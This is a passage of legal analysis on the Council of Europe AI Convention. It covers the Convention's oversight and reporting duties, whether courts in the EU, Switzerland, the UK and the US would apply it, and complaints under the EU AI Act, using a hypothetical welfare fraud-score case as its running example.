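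Amoroso does think that human rights law requires states to provide human oversight, regardless of Article 15. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to reduce foreseeable risks to people's rights. AI systems make strange mistakes that a person can often catch, because a person understands what the information means. Amoroso argues that no technical safeguard can replace this human check at present.

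The argument is plausible, but it depends heavily on the claim that nothing else would work as well, which is about technology in 2025 and may not stay true. The argument also fits poorly with Stoyanova's account of the same body of law, in which a state breaches its duty to protect people only if it failed to take reasonable measures against a risk it knew or should have known about. States have some choice about which measures to take, so a court might accept a different safeguard. When Stoyanova wrote, the European Court had ruled on facial recognition and mass surveillance but had not yet decided a case about harm from an AI system. Amoroso finds further support in Article 16, but the relevant passage obliges a Party only to adopt measures that "seek to ensure" that it adequately addresses adverse impacts.

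Even if human review were compulsory, the town would say that the woman has already had it, because a caseworker read her file. She could reply by citing Amoroso's conditions for useful oversight, under which the reviewer needs the power to override the system, training in how it fails, and an understandable explanation of its result. Working conditions also matter, because staff who are short of time or afraid of blame tend to approve whatever the system suggests. She could ask whether the caseworker knew why her score was high, and how often anyone in the office had disagreed with a score.

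## What the Convention requires on oversight bodies and reporting

Article 26 of the Convention requires every Party to make some body responsible for checking compliance. In the housing case, an inspector with access to the welfare office's files might find out in a few days how often caseworkers overrule the fraud model, which the woman cannot easily do herself. But the government chooses the body and may pick one inside its own administration. The international checks are even weaker, because governments report to a conference of other governments, and no court or expert committee examines the reports.

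### The duty to have an overseer

The Council of Europe treaty requires each Party to "establish or designate one or more effective mechanisms" to oversee compliance. Each Party must also ensure that these mechanisms work "independently and impartially" and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. If a Party has several mechanisms, or a new one separate from its existing human rights bodies, it must help these bodies cooperate "where practicable".

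This wording is firm by the treaty's standards, since only the part about cooperation has a qualifier. A policy paper would not be enough, because a body has to carry out the oversight. A critic can ask the government which body it chose and what powers that body has, and can expect a definite answer.

The duty in Article 26 applies whatever a Party has declared about private companies, because those declarations concern Chapters II to VI and Article 26 is in Chapter VII. Ukraine and Norway would therefore both need an overseer after ratification. Norway's overseer would probably have more to check, because Norway's declaration goes further than Ukraine's.

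A less obvious limit comes at the end of Article 26(2), under which the overseer checks compliance with the Convention's obligations "as given effect by the Parties". The drafters take this to mean as given effect in domestic law. Suppose national law does not require the welfare office to tell applicants about their scores. A cautious overseer could conclude that the office had broken no rule and take no further action. A bolder one could cite Article 26(1), which lacks those words, and report that the state had failed to pass the law it needed. The drafters' commentary favours the cautious overseer, but on that reading the overseer would have to ignore a state's failure to pass the required law, which is the most basic way of not complying.

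### Why Article 8 is not enough

Article 8 also covers oversight, but it requires much less than Article 26, which concerns whether the state complies with the treaty. Article 8 concerns how people oversee AI systems, and it requires measures to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risk.

The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report lists measures that might count as oversight under Article 8, including supervisory authorities and audits, but also ethical guidelines, bias-detection tools and awareness programmes. A government could probably satisfy Article 8 with a code of practice and some training. These would not satisfy Article 26, which the drafters call a "specific substantive obligation" and distinguish from the "more general" principle in Article 8.

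One of the drafters' suggestions under Article 8 is that governments could, in some cases, protect whistleblowers who report misconduct or report on "the veracity of public statements" by those who develop or use AI. An example would be an engineer who reports that a developer skipped the safety tests it advertised. Because this protection is optional, the engineer would still need a domestic whistleblowing law.

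Neither Article 8 nor Article 15 makes human oversight of AI systems compulsory. In the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026), the two rapporteurs noted this gap and cited the AI Act as an example of how to fill it.

### How independent the overseer must be

Paragraphs 141 to 144 of the Explanatory Report give governments wide discretion over how to set up oversight. Every Party already has supervisory bodies of some kind, and the report says governments should review those first. A government may then expand or redefine an existing body's functions, or create a new body, provided that the body responsible for oversight has sufficient powers and meets the conditions in Article 26.

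According to paragraph 142, the overseer should be "functionally independent" from the relevant people in the executive and the legislature. The drafters explain this as a "sufficient degree of distance" and accept that different legal systems will provide it in different ways. Their example is oversight "embedded within particular government bodies" that assess or supervise AI. A ministry could therefore house the unit that checks the ministry's own systems if the unit kept enough distance from the people who run them.

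The Convention has no rules on who appoints the head of such a unit, whether the minister can dismiss that person, or who approves the publication of its findings. Paragraph 143 adds that powers, expertise and resources help to secure independence. This is sensible, because a unit that has to borrow its only data scientist from the team under investigation is unlikely to investigate thoroughly. But the paragraph does not supply the missing rules on appointments and instructions.

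The treaty's text still sets a minimum that the commentary cannot lower. The unit is not working independently if a minister can order it to drop an investigation.

According to paragraph 144, several authorities may share the work, for instance a data protection authority and an equality body, and governments are expected to promote communication between them. Without that communication, each could assume that another was examining the welfare office's model.

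### The stricter duty in the UN disability convention

Article 33 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires each state to have a contact point in government for implementing the treaty and a separate framework for monitoring it. *What does the UN think of EU disability policy?* (Waddington, 2015) explains that the framework must include at least one independent mechanism, which should comply with the Paris Principles.

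The Paris Principles are the UN's standard for national human rights institutions. Among other things, they call for a founding law, fixed terms for members and funding that does not put the institution under the government's financial control. Government departments may take part only as advisers. Article 33 requires states only to take the Principles into account, but the UN committee of experts that reviews states' reports has treated compliance with them as the standard.

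The EU is a party to the disability convention and has already had a dispute about the independence of its monitoring framework. The European Ombudsman's *Concluding observations of the UN CRPD Committee on the initial report* (2015) lists the framework's five members at the time: the Ombudsman, the European Parliament, the European Commission, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the European Disability Forum, an umbrella organisation of disabled people. The Commission was also responsible for carrying out the convention. According to Waddington, civil society had long criticised this double role, but the Commission had remained in the framework.

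In 2015 the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities told the EU to remove the Commission from the framework. The EU's reply, which the Committee published as *Information received from the European Union on follow-up to the concluding observations* (2017), states that the Commission immediately stopped attending the framework's meetings while officials worked out how to formalise its withdrawal. The other four members kept their tasks. The Commission remained the contact point for implementation and kept handling citizens' complaints. When the Committee examined the EU again in 2025, it welcomed the participation of the Parliament, the Ombudsman and the Agency as members of the independent framework.

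The committee could not force the EU to do any of this, but it had a written standard to apply and the authority to announce publicly that the EU fell short of it. These seem to have achieved what the earlier criticism had not.

Suppose a Party to the AI Convention puts its overseer in the digital ministry, which also buys AI systems for the rest of the government, and a campaign group objects. Under a duty like Article 33, the group could check the arrangement against each of the Paris Principles and send its findings to an outside committee. Under Article 26, the ministry would quote paragraph 142, and the two sides would argue about how much distance is "sufficient", with no international expert body to settle it. The group would have a strong case only if the facts were heavily in its favour, for instance if ministers could interfere in individual investigations.

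The disability convention also requires states to involve disabled people and their organisations in monitoring, whereas Article 26 does not mention civil society.

### The EU's likely overseer

The European Commission comes closest to being a named overseer under the AI Convention. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the Commission noted that each Party would need to designate an overseer and wrote that, at EU level, it would itself "ensure monitoring and implementation of the Convention". Ten years earlier, the UN committee had told the EU to separate these two roles.

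The Council of the European Union's April 2026 decision names no body for Article 26, so there may be no formal designation. The Commission also calls the Convention's oversight system "fully consistent" with that of the AI Act, which divides enforcement between EU and national authorities, so the EU could present that whole arrangement as meeting Article 26. The Commission could reasonably claim to be independent of the companies and national governments it would oversee, but it would have much more trouble claiming independence when overseeing its own use of AI.

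The declarations that the EU, Norway and Ukraine filed with the Council of Europe do not name an oversight body. Article 26 doesn't require a government to notify anyone of its choice, so a country could designate a body in domestic law without that appearing in a treaty register.

### The Conference of the Parties

The Conference of the Parties handles follow-up at the international level and has no fixed meeting schedule. The Council of Europe's Secretary General calls a meeting when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the Parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers asks for one.

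Under Article 23, the Parties "consult periodically" to identify problems, exchange information and make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the Convention. These recommendations are not binding, though the drafters expect each Party to take them into account in good faith. The article does not expressly authorise the Parties to pass judgment on a particular country, although the OECD's policy database describes the Conference as assessing how far states have implemented the Convention and issuing findings.

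The Conference can restrict a Party's participation if that Party has lost its membership of the Council of Europe over a serious violation of the organisation's Statute, and a similar rule applies to non-members. It cannot do so because a Party has broken the AI Convention. The Council has stronger follow-up for other treaties. Under its conventions on human trafficking and on violence against women, groups of independent experts visit countries and publish reports on them.

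The Conference's rules of procedure could still strengthen the AI Convention's follow-up. The Parties must adopt these rules within twelve months of the Convention's entry into force, and the drafters say the rules must make follow-up effective. The rules could provide for something close to peer review, with questions to each government and published conclusions. But the Parties have to adopt them by consensus, so a single government could block such a review.

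The same rules would have to give the EU the 27 votes it wants, out of a total of 31 in a Conference made up of the EU and four states. If the rules allowed majority decisions, the EU could then block criticism of its own record. The other Parties have good reason to refuse, and any of them can do so because consensus is required.

### What governments must report

Each Party must submit its first report within two years of joining and then report "periodically". Even if the missing ratifications arrived before the end of December 2026, the rules of procedure would not be due until April 2028, and the first reports would not be due until April 2029.

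The reports must describe the "activities undertaken" to apply the Convention to public authorities and their contractors, and to address the risks from other private actors. A government could meet this requirement by listing laws, guidelines and workshops, without saying whether any of them worked. Article 24 does not require figures on how many complaints people made or how many systems an authority stopped, though the Conference will decide the format and could ask for such figures. The article does not require governments to publish their reports.

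### Disputes between governments

Two governments in a dispute under Article 29 could agree on arbitration or turn to the Conference, whose help would be purely consultative. Neither can use the Convention to take the other to court without its consent. A government also seems unlikely to start a dispute over how another treats its own benefit claimants.

The Convention has no international complaint procedure for individuals. The woman might eventually be able to take her case to the European Court of Human Rights, but she would have to show a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the court has no jurisdiction over complaints that a state broke the AI Convention.

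### What regulators and campaign groups can do

Article 26 is probably most useful to a regulator when it argues for funding. A data protection authority might become the overseer without any increase in its budget, with two people who can examine a machine-learning model and several hundred public-sector systems to watch. It could remind the finance ministry and parliament that the state has promised the "necessary powers, expertise and resources", which the drafters understand to include both human rights and technical knowledge. If it can currently only request documents, it could use the same argument to ask for the power to test models. The duty continues after the first year, so the authority could also object to later budget cuts on this basis.

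The finance ministry will dispute what is "necessary", and the authority is unlikely to sue its own government over it. Figures would help the authority make its case, such as the number of years it would need to inspect every system once.

A campaign group that suspects that the fraud model scores foreign-born applicants higher cannot compare the scores itself. It can send its evidence to the overseer, which may have the power to obtain the scores. Article 26 doesn't oblige the overseer to open a case or even to reply, so any such duty would have to come from national law.

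The group has more influence while parliament is still choosing the overseer. It can ask for fixed terms, a separate budget and freedom to publish, as in the Paris Principles. Article 22 allows Parties to give more protection than the Convention requires, so the government cannot cite the Convention as a reason to refuse.

Once the government has reported to the Conference, the group can ask for a copy, using freedom of information law if necessary, and write its own report on what the government left out. Groups already send parallel reports to UN committees. The rules of procedure will determine whether the Conference accepts such reports, so they are worth lobbying over in the first year.

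Article 23 also mentions public hearings "where appropriate". A hearing could let the group challenge its government's account in front of other governments and the press, but the group cannot insist on one. The most useful result would be a recommendation on the meaning of a disputed term, such as "substantially informed" when a score is used in a decision. The group could then cite it at home to the overseer, parliament or a judge.

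## Whether a court would apply the Convention

Suppose the woman who was refused housing benefit takes the town to court. Her lawyer cites Article 14(2)(c), the Convention's clause on complaints. The town's lawyer replies that the clause binds governments and gives her nothing to rely on. If she lives in an EU country, the judge would have to decide the point by applying a test that the EU's Court of Justice devised in 1987. Swiss judges have a similar test, and a British judge would side with the town almost at once. But a judge who refuses to apply the clause may still take it into account when interpreting national law, and the Convention is more likely to help her that way.

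### Before the Convention enters into force

At present no judge has a duty to apply the Convention. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but is not yet bound by it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, as long as entry into force is not unduly delayed.

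This duty is narrow. Norway has signed, but it does not have to start complying, so a Norwegian welfare office can go on using scores without telling anyone. A signatory would breach the duty only by doing something that made later compliance pointless. Such a breach is hard to imagine because the treaty mostly requires laws and procedures, which a parliament can always pass later. A government that ordered its ministries to destroy every record of how their AI systems reached decisions might come close. A signatory can also end the duty with a letter, as the United States did in 2002 when it told the UN that it would not join the treaty creating the International Criminal Court.

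A company once won a case on this basis. In December 1993 the EU's Council of Ministers put a customs duty on gearboxes from an Austrian car-parts factory. A week earlier, the European Communities had deposited their approval of the European Economic Area agreement, which ruled out such duties and was due to take effect on 1 January 1994. In *Opel Austria v Council* (1997), the EU's Court of First Instance annulled the duty. It reasoned that once the Communities had approved an agreement and the starting date was known, a trader could rely on any provisions that would have direct effect, meaning that a person could rely on them in a domestic court without further legislation.

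It is doubtful that any provision of the AI Convention will have direct effect, and nobody knows when the Convention will enter into force, although the EU has approved it too.

A judge may still mention a treaty that is not in force, as a sign of how the law is developing. No court appears to have decided a case based on the AI Convention yet. Existing rulings on public-sector AI rest on older law. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch system that combined personal data from many government sources to flag people for fraud investigations. It found the legislation behind the system too opaque to satisfy Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. For a claimant with a fraud score, that judgment is currently much better authority than the AI Convention.

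### The EU's test for direct effect

Once in force, the Convention will bind the EU and, under Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, its member states, although none of them has signed it. National judges in the EU will have to treat it as part of EU law, but that does not determine whether an individual can rely on a particular clause.

The test comes from *Demirel*, a 1987 case about a Turkish woman who had joined her husband in Germany on a visitor's visa. When the visa ran out, the city of Schwäbisch Gmünd ordered her to leave. She relied on the European Community's association agreement with Turkey, which promised to introduce free movement of workers in stages. The Court of Justice held that a provision in such an agreement applies directly if it contains a clear and precise obligation that does not depend on any later measure. The judge must consider the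 provision's wording and the purpose and nature of the whole agreement. Mrs Demirel lost because the provisions on free movement set out a programme for governments to implement later.

The AI Convention's form counts against a claimant. An ordinary convention can give rights to people and companies, as Stoyanova points out, but the negotiators chose the looser framework type. The preamble refers to this "framework character" and to the possibility of further agreements on specific issues.

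The EU's own documents are less conclusive. In its April 2026 decision, the Council of the European Union said that EU law would be the exclusive means of implementing the Convention. A government lawyer would argue that this leaves no room for a judge to apply the treaty itself. But the decision does not expressly bar people from invoking the Convention in court, as the Council did for the EU's trade agreement with South Korea. When it approved the signing of that agreement, it expressly ruled out direct reliance on it in EU and national courts. The omission helps a claimant a little, but a clause may still be too vague for a court to apply.

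### Applying the test to complaints, safeguards and oversight

A court is more likely to apply Article 14(2)(c) than any other provision of the Convention. The article calls for an effective possibility to complain to competent authorities. It describes a result and identifies who should benefit, and it lacks the qualifiers that weaken nearby provisions.

The claimant could also point to a case in which a clause had direct effect even though it required officials to act. A power station run by the French electricity company EDF released fresh water and silt into the Étang de Berre, a saltwater lagoon near Marseille. Local fishermen sued EDF under a protocol on pollution of the Mediterranean, which allowed certain discharges only with a permit from the authorities. In July 2004 the Court of Justice held that the fishermen could rely on the protocol in a French court.

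A judge can easily check whether a permit exists, but Article 14(2)(c) requires the state to "adopt or maintain measures" without specifying which authority should receive complaints or what it should do with them. If the country has no suitable authority, the judge would have to create one, which is work for a legislature. The claimant's case is stronger if an authority with the right powers already exists and has turned her away because a caseworker, not a machine, signed the refusal. The judge would then only have to order it to accept her complaint. I still expect most courts would refuse, because the state must take measures but can choose which ones.

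Article 15(1), on procedural safeguards, is worded more firmly, but a court is less likely to apply it. It provides for safeguards "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law", so a judge has to look to other law to find out what they are. Under Article 15(2), states need only "seek to ensure" that people are told they are dealing with a machine, so a court is unlikely to find a precise obligation there.

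Article 26 requires each Party to set up or designate an overseer, which is by definition a further measure. If a Party has not done so, a judge could not do it instead. If an overseer exists, courts know how to assess its independence, but a claimant would still have to show that Article 26 gives her a right to an independent overseer, and the article does not mention individuals.

A German or Austrian claimant should cite the English or French text, because the EU's German translation, *Rahmenübereinkommen des Europarats über künstliche Intelligenz und Menschenrechte, Demokratie und Rechtsstaatlichkeit*, makes Article 14 look even more like an instruction to governments. It calls the article's remedies "Abhilfemaßnahmen" (corrective measures), a weaker word than "Rechtsbehelf", which German lawyers would normally use for a legal remedy.

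### The Slovak brown bear

A clause that fails the test can still change the outcome of a case. In the leading example, a Slovak environmental group, Lesoochranárske zoskupenie VLK, asked to take part in official proceedings on exceptions to the protection of brown bears. The environment ministry refused because Slovak law did not treat such groups as parties. The group relied on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental matters. Article 9(3) gives members of the public access to procedures for challenging breaches of environmental law, if they meet any criteria in national law.

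In case C-240/09 (2011), the Court of Justice held that Article 9(3) had no direct effect because it depended on those national criteria. But it told the Slovak court to interpret its procedural rules, as far as possible, so that the group could challenge the decision. EU law protected the bear, and the Court did not want that protection to go unenforced for lack of a claimant.

Lawyers call this consistent interpretation. Suppose national law entitles benefit claimants to "the documents on which the decision is based". The town argues that this means the payslips and the application form, while the woman with the fraud score argues that it includes the score. Both readings are possible, so the judge should prefer the one that fits Article 14(2) and give her the score. If the statute instead made risk scores confidential, the judge could not use consistent interpretation to override it.

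The bear case would help a campaign group less than it appears to. The Aarhus Convention exists to give the public, including environmental groups, access to these procedures. The AI Convention has no such purpose, and its drafters left complaints by groups to national law. A judge who interprets a standing rule in the light of the AI Convention may therefore find nothing in the Convention that favours the group. The group would also need a right in EU law to serve the same function as the bear's protected status. Data protection law or the AI Act might provide one.

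In 2017, in a case about a snow-making plant at an Austrian ski resort, the Court of Justice went further and held that a national judge must set aside a procedural rule that the judge cannot reconcile with the Aarhus clause. But the Court combined the clause with Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy for rights under EU law. A claimant who could rely on Article 47 with the AI Act or data protection law might not need the Convention.

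The Convention is also unlikely to help anyone overturn a part of the AI Act that falls short of the Convention's requirements. In 2015 the Court refused to let environmental groups use the same Aarhus clause to challenge an EU regulation, again because the clause was not precise enough.

### How the Commission could enforce the Convention

The European Commission can sue a member state for failing to fulfil its obligations under EU law, including obligations under agreements that the EU has concluded. It can do so even if the agreement does not have direct effect. If the state loses and still does not comply, the Commission can return to court and ask for a fine.

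It did this over the same French lagoon. France objected that the Court had no jurisdiction because no EU legislation dealt with discharges of fresh water and silt. The Court disagreed in October 2004, reasoning that EU law already covered most of the field of water protection, so the EU had an interest in France complying with the whole agreement. It found that France had not done enough to prevent serious and lasting pollution.

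That objection would be even weaker under the AI Convention, since the European Commission has argued that the AI Act already covers most of the Convention's content. So if a member state gave people no way to complain about an AI system, the Commission could in principle rely on Article 14(2)(c) even though the woman could not. It could also argue that a national overseer lacked independence. In 2010 it won a case against Germany because regional governments could supervise the authorities meant to protect personal data "with complete independence". That phrase came from an EU directive and is stricter than Article 26, but the judgment shows that a court can draw specific requirements from such words.

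Anyone may complain to the Commission free of charge, but the Commission does not have to act, because the Court has long held that the Commission decides whether to sue. It would probably prefer to sue under the AI Act, where the duties are more detailed, and use the Convention where the Act has gaps. It is also unlikely to sue a member state over an arrangement the state copied from the Commission.

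### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights has no jurisdiction over breaches of the AI Convention, but it can use the treaty to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights. Stoyanova says the court routinely uses outside sources this way, including other Council of Europe treaties, and expects the AI Convention's principles to influence human rights law by the same route.

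The Strasbourg court explained its approach in *Demir and Baykara v Turkey* (2008). A union of Turkish municipal workers had signed a collective agreement with the city of Gaziantep, and the Turkish courts treated it as void because civil servants had no right to make one. The Strasbourg court looked at international labour treaties and the European Social Charter, including articles that Turkey had chosen not to accept. Turkey objected to being judged by rules it had not agreed to. The court answered that a state need not have ratified every treaty the court considers, provided that the treaties show common ground among modern societies, and it found a violation of freedom of association.

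A claimant in France or Poland could cite the AI Convention before the European Court of Human Rights even though neither country has signed it. This could matter a great deal, given how few states have ratified the Convention. The claim would have to rest on a right under the European Convention on Human Rights, most likely Article 8. The *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), the German edition of a review by the Swiss justice office (Bundesamt für Justiz), outlines how the court could treat a state's failure to adopt a measure that the AI Convention calls for as a breach of its Article 8 duty to protect private life. The office adds that this would create two classes of Party, since people in Canada or Japan have no access to the Strasbourg court.

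The court has already ruled on the use of one AI technology without relying on the Convention. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), it found that the Moscow police had violated a protester's rights by using facial recognition to identify and find him. It considered non-binding Council of Europe guidelines on facial recognition, among other materials, so it is very unlikely to refuse to consider a treaty.

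It is unclear how much the treaty would help a claimant, because a government can cite it too. If a claimant argued that Article 8 requires a human to review every automated decision, the government would reply that the negotiators considered such a right and took it out, so there is no common ground. The claimant could answer that Article 21 of the AI Convention preserves existing rights, but that doesn't show that the right existed. The AI Convention is probably most persuasive where its text is firm, such as on keeping records of risky systems and giving people enough information to contest a decision.

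The route is also slow. The woman must first use the remedies available at home, and a Strasbourg judgment may come years after the refusal. A campaign group can rarely apply in its own name. In a 2024 climate case, the court drew on the Aarhus Convention in making an exception for a Swiss association of older women, but it tied the exception to the special features of climate change.

### Switzerland

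Switzerland is the signatory where a judge is most likely to consider applying the Convention directly. A ratified treaty becomes part of Swiss law without a statute, and a person can rely on any provision that is concrete enough. *Friendliness Towards International Law in Swiss Law*, a study of the Federal Supreme Court's rulings on this question, concludes that the court's practice is friendly to international law.

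According to the Bundesamt für Justiz, the Federal Supreme Court asks whether a provision is unconditional and clear enough to decide a particular case. A strong need to protect the individual counts in favour of direct application. Complex subject matter, high costs and major effects on the state as a whole count against it, and the court is reluctant to apply a provision directly where it would have to make a political judgment. The office applied these criteria and concluded that the Convention generally addresses states and does not apply directly. It did not rule out that a court might decide otherwise in an individual case.

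If a court ever applies the Convention, Article 14(2)(b) seems a better candidate than the complaint clause. It requires information sufficient to contest a decision, and Swiss judges already routinely decide whether an authority has given adequate reasons. But a judge would first have to decide whether the score "substantially informed" the refusal, which is difficult because the drafters left each Party to define that phrase.

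If someone sued because the state had not done what the Convention requires, the court could also reach a halfway result, calling on the legislature to act without ordering a particular solution. The Bundesamt für Justiz expects the court to stop at this kind of ruling, an "Appellentscheid", where the treaty does not specify how the state must act. It cites as precedent a 2011 case about a canton that had abolished its gender equality commission. The situation would be similar if Switzerland ratified the Convention and then failed to provide an overseer. The ruling would embarrass the government but give the claimant no remedy.

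These questions may never arise, because the government intends to pass the necessary legislation. The Swiss constitution requires an act of parliament for important rules on people's rights and duties, so a ministry could not implement the whole Convention by circular. Burkhalter's *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for a draft, ahead of the consultation in spring 2027. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026), the justice office is in charge.

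The general rules will cover only areas that affect fundamental rights, and the government wants to make other changes sector by sector. Guidelines and voluntary commitments will supplement the binding rules (Inside IT, *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln*, 2026). The government has already published a toolkit to help companies and trade associations write their own codes.

After the consultation, the bill has to pass both chambers of parliament, and opponents can force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures. Swiss ratification before 2028 therefore looks unlikely. A federal act also might not cover the woman's welfare office, because cantonal law governs most data processing by cantonal and municipal authorities. Her canton might have to legislate as well.

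### The United Kingdom

In Britain, a treaty gives people no rights in court unless a statute gives effect to it, because ministers make treaties and could otherwise legislate without Parliament. The House of Lords applied this rule in 1989 to creditors of the International Tin Council, which had collapsed with huge debts, and the Supreme Court confirmed it in the 2017 *Miller* case on leaving the EU.

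A judge may use a ratified treaty to resolve an ambiguity in a statute, on the assumption that Parliament did not mean to breach the country's international obligations. Benefit claimants who have asked courts to do more with such treaties have had little success. In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by families to a rule that limited child tax credit to two children. The families had relied partly on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, but the court said that British courts cannot decide whether the country has broken a treaty that Parliament has not incorporated into domestic law.

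The AI Convention can affect British cases through the Strasbourg court, because the Human Rights Act 1998 lets people rely on the European Convention on Human Rights in British courts and requires judges to take Strasbourg rulings into account. If the Strasbourg court used the AI Convention to widen Article 8, British judges would normally follow. They have also applied Article 8 to AI without the AI Convention. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

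The British government must normally lay the AI Convention before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. During that time the House of Commons can object and delay ratification, and it can do so repeatedly. This step would not give anyone a claim in court, so a British campaign group would do better to focus on the wording of any implementing bill and ask for it to include a right to sue.

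### The United States

The US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but American courts apply a treaty directly only if it is self-executing. Other treaties need an act of Congress.

The main modern authority is *Medellín v Texas* (2008). José Medellín, a Mexican on death row in Texas, did not learn of his right to contact his consulate until after his conviction. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and others like it. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with that court's decisions. The US Supreme Court read these words as a promise of future action by the political branches. It held that the ruling was not enforceable law in Texas, which executed Medellín later that year.

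The AI Convention's usual wording, that each Party "shall adopt or maintain measures", looks even more like a promise of future action. The Senate could remove any doubt by declaring that the treaty is not self-executing, as it did in 1992 with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. American courts have since refused to enforce the covenant directly. Under an old rule of interpretation, judges should avoid reading a statute in a way that breaks international law if another reading is possible. But the rule applies only when a federal statute is ambiguous, and Congress has passed little legislation that would govern a welfare office's fraud model.

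The United States is unlikely to ratify the Convention. Ratification would normally require the president to send it to the Senate and two-thirds of the senators present to approve it. The Biden administration signed the Convention, but the Trump administration is hostile to international rules on AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The signature still stands, so the Article 18 duty arguably still applies, but an American claimant has no realistic way to enforce it.

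## What people in the European Union can enforce through the AI Act

The housing benefit applicant with the fraud score has better prospects if she lives in the EU. The EU has ratified the Convention and declared that it applies the treaty to private actors through the AI Act. National courts apply the Act without further legislation, so she need not argue about direct effect. The Act gives her a right to complain and a right to an explanation. But most of the duties a welfare office could breach do not apply yet, and the Act provides no procedure for overturning the refusal of her benefit or compensating her.

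### How the AI Act stands in for the Convention

Article 3 of the Council of the European Union's decision makes EU law the only means of implementing the Convention in the Union, but this is an internal rule. If Canada ratified the Convention, it could still object that EU law fell short of what the Convention requires.

The rule matters more to national parliaments. The Council describes the AI Act as "generally based on full harmonisation", which means member states usually may not add stricter requirements for AI systems. If the Act gives benefit applicants less information than Article 14 of the Convention requires, a parliament could probably still improve its own rules on welfare appeals or access to files, but it would have a weaker legal case for ordering developers to add features to scoring software.

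Under Article 27(2) of the Convention, Parties that are EU members apply EU rules in their relations with each other on the matters the treaty covers, as long as this does not undermine the treaty's object and purpose or its full application towards other Parties. The same applies to other Parties to the extent that EU rules bind them, which could include Norway through the European Economic Area agreement.

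A government might cite Article 27(2) to argue that the AI Act replaces the Convention inside the EU. The clause currently has no effect because no member state has joined the Convention. If the member states joined alongside the Union, the clause would govern their dealings with one another, not what a resident can claim from her own government.

In its 2025 proposal, the European Commission argued that the Act and the Convention match closely, and that both provide for record-keeping, disclosure to authorities and affected people, and complaints to a competent authority. The texts mostly support this, but the match looks much weaker given the dates and the results of each procedure.

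### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include evaluating, for public authorities, whether people are eligible for essential benefits. The organisations that make and use such systems must keep records and provide for human oversight. They must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, which would give the applicant the notice that the Convention does not clearly require.

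These duties were due on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, because neither the technical standards nor many of the national authorities were ready. The main dates are now these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including social scoring |
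| 27 July 2026 | Collective actions by consumer organisations |
| 2 August 2026 | General rules, including those on complaints and explanations |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
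| 2 August 2030 | Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last date comes from a transitional rule in Article 111(2). If a high-risk system is in service before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. A system intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a bank's loan-scoring system has no final date. The rule also covers later copies. If a developer sold one copy of the fraud model before the December 2027 cutoff, a town could buy the same unchanged model in 2029 and not have to comply until August 2030.

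If the Convention enters into force in 2027, the EU could be a Party for three years while its main implementing law largely exempts existing welfare systems. For those systems, it would have to cite data protection and equality law instead.

The transitional rule does not protect banned systems, and enforcement of the older bans formally began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's note *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The applicant might be able to use the ban on social scoring now. It covers scores based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics if the scores lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans give the example of a welfare agency that predicts fraud from facts with no apparent connection to it, such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse.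 The applicant would first have to find out what information the town's model uses. The model may already be illegal if it uses unrelated facts like these, but probably is not if it uses declared income and past overpayments.

### Complaints to a market surveillance authority

Article 85 of the AI Act, reproduced in EdLaw's *Remedies and penalties*, lets "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. These authorities are public bodies that check whether products on sale or in use comply with EU rules. The complaint can be about the developer of an AI system or an organisation that uses it, including a town.

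People can complain even if they were not the ones harmed. This goes further than the Convention, which provides a complaint procedure only for "persons concerned". A campaign group that studies welfare algorithms could complain in its own name, without finding an applicant who knows that a model scored her.

An authority that receives a complaint must take it into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 does not require a decision or set a deadline. EU data protection law is much stricter. People can take a data protection authority to court if it neither handles their complaint nor reports on its progress within three months. National administrative law may give AI Act complainants a similar remedy, but that will vary from country to country. An authority that left complaints unanswered would hardly provide the "effective possibility" to complain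 that Article 14(2)(c) of the Convention calls for.

The authority can investigate a complaint and order the developer or the town to correct or withdraw the system, but a successful complaint would not get the applicant her benefit. She still has to appeal under welfare law to have the refusal reversed.

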